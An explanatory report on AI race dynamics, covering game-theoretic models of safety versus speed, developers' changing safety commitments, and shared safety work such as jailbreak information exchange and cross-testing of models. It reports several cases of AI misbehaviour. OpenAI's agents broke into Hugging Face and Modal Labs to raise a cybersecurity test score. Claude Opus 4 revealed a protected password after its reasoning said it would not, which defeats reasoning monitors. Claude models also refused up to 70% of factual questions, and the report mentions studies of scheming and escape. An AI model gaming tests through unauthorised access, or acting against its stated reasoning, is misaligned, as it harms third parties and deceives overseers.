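A company that spends less on safety may finish its models sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

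A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain equals the loss when:

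*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies the model's formulas with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
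| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes losing worse, so they take more risks to avoid it. More teams usually increase the danger too, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others. For example, when the importance of skill (*µ*) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

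In this model, knowing how capable the teams are increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak has more reason to neglect safety, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. This weakens the case for developers being more open with each other. But the teams in the model choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to reach an agreement or to punish a team that breaks one.

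People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their rivals' choices. In the game, a player who always developed safely had an expected payoff of 59 against a rival who did the same, but only 5.4 against a rival who never developed safely.

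### What newer models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest, and racing flat out forever is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Both companies would prefer the slower one, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too.

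In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its best AI systems for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The 2013 result was the opposite, but this one probably fits today's developers better, since they release new systems every few months and can react to each other. The 2013 result would matter more if one system could decide the race permanently.

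*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed amount of industry resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

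*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies would develop AI when competing than under a rule that set the same pace for all of them. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
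|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One rule for three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the table is not a forecast. The comparison between rows is more informative. The common rule in the last row maximizes the companies' own expected profits without counting anyone else's losses, so even entirely selfish companies would want to go much more slowly if they could all do it together.

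Companies in the model race mainly because of what each could win. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated danger by at least 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. About 0.075 of the racing company's threshold comes from the chance to take the commercial lead from its rivals, and only 0.005 comes from ignoring the danger it creates for them.

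The models differ on how much one careful company can slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down as well. In Gan's main scenario, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one company and only partly match a large one. A company that puts survival first may therefore have some influence over its rivals, but it cannot count on it.

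Pachocki describes the same conflict within OpenAI. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd given the stakes. Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he considers this the only way to remain at the frontier. He doesn't necessarily think greatly speeding up AI research is right for the field as a whole. His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the same weekend Pachocki called for slowdowns, the company described how it was using AI to speed up its research.

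Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. His company, OpenAI, has not always helped to create such standards. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can support common rules in general and dislike a particular bill, but it is easier to believe that competition prevents it from slowing down if it supports rules that would bind its competitors too.

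### How priorities drift

Competition can also change a company from within. Suppose its leaders start with a strict rule against releasing models they can't control. They need money for chips, so they raise it from investors who expect revenue to grow. Managers then set sales targets and promote the people who meet them. The rule can weaken without anyone deciding that safety matters less, because people can see the revenue lost to a delay but not the accident it may have prevented.

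Departures can add to the drift. Safety researcher Steven Adler called the global race to AGI a "very risky gamble" when he left OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Coxon and Benton later left Anthropic with similar worries. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would vote to delay a risky model. If ten of them resign and only two of their ten replacements would vote the same way, the number falls to 32, although nobody has changed their mind. Selection can also work the other way. Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried suggests that worried people often stay, and Amodei's account of recruiting suggests that a reputation for safety attracts more of them.

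A company's idea of "safe enough" can also shift. If it approves each new model that is no more than 10% riskier than the last, each step looks small, but after ten models it accepts up to 2.6 times the original risk. Similarly, if every company promises to be as careful as its rivals, they can all become less careful together without breaking the promise. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until nobody gains by cutting further.

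When Anthropic weakened a safety pledge in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Frontier Voices). Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment that sets off alarms. Loosening a rule is not always a sign of drift, since a company may have learned that the rule was badly designed, but Kaplan cited competition rather than new evidence that the models were safe.

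### What shared research could change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing companies would cooperate on safety. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, identify five conditions that help:

- Each company trusts that the others will cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
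- A company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Let *p* be a company's confidence that the other will contribute. Contributing is the better choice if:

*p* × (gain if both contribute) + (1 − *p*) × (gain if it contributes alone) > *p* × (gain if only the other contributes) + (1 − *p*) × (gain if neither does)

In the two-company example, no value of *p* satisfies this, because a company's payoff is always 1 higher if it leaves the work to the other, so trust alone is not enough. The next table changes the payoffs one at a time, and each row keeps the earlier changes. The numbers are invented.

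| Change | Both contribute | It contributes alone | Only the other contributes | Neither | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
| Free-riding costs 1.5 in lost reputation | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | Above 67% |
| Contributing alone costs less | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Above 50% |
| Joint work produces better results | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Above 25% |
| Neglecting safety hurts both | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Above 0% |

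A joint research programme could help with several of these conditions. It would make safety cheaper for each company by sharing the costs and avoiding duplicate work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safer designs can make a model perform worse, and recommends measuring this loss and finding ways to reduce it. If companies shared the results of that work, each could use safer designs with less loss of performance.

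A programme could also set a common standard of evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body that might do this, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. When each company chooses its own tests, an executive under pressure can choose an easier one. Shared tests would make it harder to change the meaning of "safe" without anyone noticing, and a safety team that wanted a delay could point out that rivals had to meet the same standard.

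Finally, each company could see that the others were paying too. Askell and colleagues argue that public information about joint investments, together with personal contact between researchers, makes it clearer who is working on what. This would weaken the argument that being careful only helps less careful rivals. They warn, however, that a loss of trust can lead to further distrust, and that a company may neglect safety unintentionally because it doesn't foresee the consequences. Companies that shared a budget would not detect that kind of neglect unless someone also checked how each one used the results.

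### When safety gets cheaper

Shared research could also encourage companies to take more risks, as some people drive faster when they wear a seatbelt. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a new method cuts a model's risk from 10% to 5%. If the company then builds a more capable model that is twice as dangerous, the risk returns to 10%.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) explores how one company's safety priority could weaken in a competition to build AI. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains that competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. The exception is a company that is already making its AI about as capable as it can. That company cannot gain performance by taking more risk, so any safety improvement makes its AI safer. A small improvement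 can therefore do more good at a reckless company like this than at a fairly careful one.

When shared safety research lowers a careful company's risk, the company's response depends on what it means by putting survival first. A company that gives survival absolute priority would keep the whole reduction in risk, while one that sets a risk cap could build more capable models until its risk reached the cap again. The company with a cap would have to lower it as safety methods improved, or the shared research would mostly lead to more capable models.

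In Gan's model of three racing companies, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no company changed speed. But the companies respond by raising capabilities research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26–34% of the gain. The model leaves out revenue from customers, which would give real companies a reason to move less computing power into research.

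In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes racing less attractive because a company that keeps to the pace of that research gives up less growth. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, speeding that research up from half to nine-tenths of the top speed of capabilities lowers the level of danger at which racing stops being stable by four-fifths. The model conflicts with Gan's mainly because Gan's companies choose one speed for the whole period, while Fudenberg and Koh's can reward each other's restraint. Together, this work suggests that sharing safety research could help much less than the technical results imply, though it doesn't show that sharing is useless.

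Companies would also have to continue the work as their models become more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "safety tax", meaning that a more capable system can cost more to make as safe as a less capable one. A method that companies developed together for this year's models may therefore be inadequate for the next ones.

### Customers and the remaining race

Competition can also make companies safer. Drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, but they don't all skip safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. Customers of AI companies also want systems that don't leak their data or delete their files. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may prefer to wait and learn from its rivals' experiments rather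 than be first, although it also finds conditions in which companies release too early.

These incentives are weakest for extinction. Customers notice ordinary errors, but they can't tell whether a model would try to escape human control once it became capable enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, hard to trace or fall on people who aren't their customers. Courts can't compensate anyone after extinction, and even in a smaller catastrophe a company can't pay out more than it has. It is also unclear whether competition has spread good practice so far. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rivals may have safety policies like Anthropic's because they face the same pressure from regulators, not because they are copying it.

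Shared safety research also does not reduce the reward for winning the race, which is the cause of most of the rushing in Gan's model. Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so each company still gains just as much by going faster. The race could also undermine the research itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment and make it much harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

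Sharing capabilities research would do more to end the race. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no company could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But this would be a risky way to make real companies more careful, because they would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

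In a January 2026 passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". He meant laws that bind the companies directly or give them a reason to do the research.

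## What has become of developers' safety commitments

If competition leads a company to give safety less priority, that should be visible in whether it has kept its past promises. Since 2023, AI developers have dropped some safety promises, rewritten others and kept a few. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down in ways they had never promised to.

### Two promises from OpenAI

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to assist a careful rival that is close to building AGI. The company came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when its board removed Altman as chief executive and approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, Altman returned within days, and the two companies still compete.

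Outsiders can't show that OpenAI has broken this promise, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. The clause also works best if one company is clearly ahead, because when the leading American developers are only a few months apart, each can claim that no rival is about to succeed first.

OpenAI's other promise was easier to check. In July 2023 it announced a superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to try to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. Leike wrote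 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company promises 20 of its 100 units of computing power and has 1,000 units two years later, the promised 20 are only 2% of the total. OpenAI seems to have fallen short even though the promise was becoming easier to keep.

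### Exceptions for careless rivals

Some companies set out in advance when they may relax their safeguards. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine doing so only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and that it would consult governments first.

By October 2024 the exception was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

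OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that year that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

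The reasoning behind these exceptions is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If one model already gives terrorists the help they need, a second adds little risk. But each model that its developer cannot control is another chance of disaster. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 3.96%, nearly double the risk from one.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

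In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Kaplan pointed to competitors as a reason. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company also blamed a regulatory climate in which national competitiveness had come to matter more than precaution.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, including three times within ten weeks. It publishes marked-up copies, so anyone can see what changed. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, and a company that can rewrite its own rules this often is bound by them only while it agrees with them.

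In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, called for an arrangement that would bind all developers and let them and governments slow down or pause together. They argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise about its own conduct within the previous four months.

Anthropic has kept some smaller promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company already paid hundreds of outsiders to look for them. It aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that was at least as good as all of those people combined at finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. By its own assessment, it reached the goal on October 6, nearly three months early.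 Competition threatens this kind of promise less than most, because keeping it did not require Anthropic to delay a model.

Safeguards can also lapse by accident. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company's policy had not changed, but during that time its protection against chemical and biological misuse was weaker than it believed.

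### What compliance studies found

Individual cases can mislead, because broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. Several groups have therefore scored many companies against the same standard.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and labeling AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

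The low score for protecting weights is weak evidence that companies are careless with them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing their models, and a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it would score zero. The study is stronger evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies keep their promises.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made stricter promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite fits poorly with the second promise, since the company no longer commits to stopping whenever it cannot contain the risk.

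Some companies published safety documents late. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but released it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honoring them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks companies had published against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. These scores measure how good the plans are, not how well companies follow them.

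The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to tracking companies over time. A panel of independent experts grades each company from A to F on many indicators, including its risk assessments, governance and published policies. The table gives the overall grades from three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
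| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No company got more than a D in either 2025 edition for existential safety, the category closest to the question of putting survival first. It covers a company's plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has a view about what an adequate plan would look like, but Hubinger has also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

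The overall grades rose in the same period that OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals, and this rise is evidence against a steady decline in safety commitments. But the criteria and the panel changed between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about its policies without making them stricter. All three editions also came out before Anthropic's rewrite and the 2026 break-ins.

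### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy includes a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

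Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same report that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold and so understated the acceleration.

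METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the previous edition, from February 2026, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

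METR's own estimate is that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this is uncertain. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to try the models itself. Most of the team agreed on the doubling, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old speed. Test scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR thought that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase.

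Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and if so, competition is limiting outside scrutiny even at a company that invites it.

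On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. An earlier version of the document had warned only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement is about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier statement is about a single model.

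In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had expected a company that crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic instead announced that it had met the threshold, shortly before its stock market listing, when bad news could have been expensive. This is one of the better examples of a company applying its own rules. But Anthropic made the announcement after outside evaluators had published their doubts, and in a document that could not legally mislead investors. Either pressure might have led to the announcement even without a voluntary policy.

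### Pauses and outside evaluators

OpenAI paused in July 2026 because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents, which were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios reports that Altman said the incident forced the pause, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The company later expanded the monitoring of its models. OpenAI paused in response to an accident that could have happened again, rather than to keep a promise.

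Companies have also let outsiders look more closely at how they use AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape the companies' control. The study ended four months before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, so the companies did not take part merely in response to the break-ins.

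The terms of such reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since promised evaluators much wider access. Amodei writes that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have now started work at the company. A review that the company can veto is still useful, but readers don't learn about any that it blocks.

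Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to stay true to its mission. The company's delay of its next model in November supports this. However, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so it seems to have required fairly little sacrifice.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest commitments are among the vaguest. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions between leaders, then ran confidential talks and published ten principles on December 4.

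Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headline principles. The most relevant are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Others concern honesty, work, education, the environment and sharing AI's benefits fairly. The first calls AI "an essential engine of human progress". The text mentions "potential existential risks", as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports, but none of the headline principles ranks preventing them above anything else.

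Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which matters because signing them would be a stronger promise than helping to write them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says only that participants from these companies and Amazon contributed to the text. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories.

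The principles carry no penalties, and nobody has the job of checking whether companies follow them. The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as if they alone decided what happens.

Supporters hope that journalists and politicians will quote the principles back at companies that ignore them. This might work for some of the detailed guidance, such as letting people appeal to a human when AI is involved in a major decision about their health or education. It would be much harder with "prudence at the frontier", because a company could describe almost any schedule as prudent. OpenAI did not keep its superalignment promise, but people could tell because the promise included a number. At the launch, Hassabis said that safety and security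 research needed ten times more resources and talent, but none of the headline principles commits a company to providing any.

### Why the commitments changed

Competition is only one possible reason for these changes. The table pairs each explanation with the case it fits best and the case it fits worst.

| Explanation | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not share the burden of safety | Exceptions for careless rivals | OpenAI's 2026 pause |
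| Revenue | End of the superalignment team | Anthropic's threshold announcement before its listing |
| New evidence about risk | OpenAI's 2026 pause | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause |
| Government pressure | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | End of the superalignment team |
| Change of leadership | End of the superalignment team | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause |

Anthropic's dropped promise is the most informative case because it rules out two of the explanations. Amodei has led the company throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain the decision. Evidence that AI was safer than expected could have justified a looser policy, but the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports.

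Government pressure explains less of the weakening in safety commitments than Anthropic suggested. The company had already made an exception for careless rivals in October 2024, before President Trump took office and turned federal policy against AI regulation. OpenAI failed to give its superalignment team the promised computing power while the Biden administration was asking companies for more safety work. The change in federal policy may have made promises easier to drop, but some had already weakened.

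Revenue and competition are harder to separate, because a company that delays a product loses money partly by losing customers to rivals. One test is whether the company supports rules that would slow all developers equally. A company worried mainly about rivals should welcome such rules, while one that mainly wants to sell its next model sooner should resist them. Anthropic has asked for such rules since it weakened its own promise, which makes its complaint about competitors more believable.

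The superalignment team's failure had too many possible causes for us to learn much from it. Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had voted to remove Altman and lost his board seat when Altman came back, so he had much less influence in the team's last six months. OpenAI was also growing quickly and needed computing power for its products, and it did not blame the failure on its rivals.

None of these cases directly tests whether the lack of shared research was to blame, because there was no large joint programme to compare them with. A joint programme might have helped the superalignment team if OpenAI had signed a contract to supply computing power, because its partners could then have challenged a refusal as a breach. It would probably have done less to save Anthropic's promise to pause, because sharing research reduces the expense of safety work but doesn't keep a company that pauses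 alone from falling behind its competitors.

The restraint AI companies showed in 2026 shows that they can become more careful without a joint programme, even when competition is fierce. They were responding to new evidence, since their own models had broken into other companies' computers and were speeding up AI research. But the companies have risked little by pausing so far. If one held back for a year while its rivals moved ahead, that would be much stronger evidence that a company can keep prioritising safety under competition.

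By January 15, 2027, Anthropic plans to publish a policy on how fast it should develop AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the company includes another exception for when rivals are less careful, the policy could stop applying just when the race is most dangerous.

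## Ways to organise safety research across companies

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety, but they pool very little. They warn each other about attacks on their models, two have tested each other's models, and several have paid into a small common fund. Larger proposals would combine staff and computing power, or even move frontier model development into one laboratory. Pooling more could produce better research, but companies would have to reveal more to their rivals and give up more control.

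### Warnings about flaws and threats

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as hackers trying to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without supervision.

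A company that finds a jailbreak can warn its rivals before attackers try it on their models. The rivals may use the warning only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the permitted uses, which include testing models, improving defenses and creating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps.

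About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how large they were. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, adds that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

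The Forum deliberately limited the agreement to flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. It argues that well-defined categories help information reach the teams that can act on it, and that companies stop sharing when they fear lawsuits, penalties or helping their competitors. This narrow scope works well for jailbreaks, but it does not clearly include new methods for aligning superintelligence, the research that matters most for preventing extinction.

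Companies share information most readily when doing so serves both safety and profit. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The copying is done by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, explained in testimony to Congress titled *The AI Security Landscape* that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. Preventing it is therefore a safety measure, but it also protects the companies' revenue.

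The Forum has also begun to standardize how companies judge what they share. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common scale for jailbreaks that help hackers. The scale rates each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without such a scale, one company might rush to fix a flaw that another ignores. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

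### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The table gives its main findings.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
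|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 and much better than its other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini did better than the Claude models |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
| Avoiding scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden aim | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best |

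In one test relevant to monitoring models' written reasoning, OpenAI gave Claude Opus 4 a password to protect and then tried to trick it into repeating its instructions. The model recognized the trick and wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal the password, but revealed it anyway. Anyone who had checked only the reasoning would have concluded that the password was safe.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

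The exercise was more useful for finding problems than for ranking the two companies. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered situations outside its usual research, such as whistleblowing. But one of OpenAI's own tests reused prompts that people had written while attacking particular models, and the other models tested might have different weaknesses. Automatic grading also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for grading errors.

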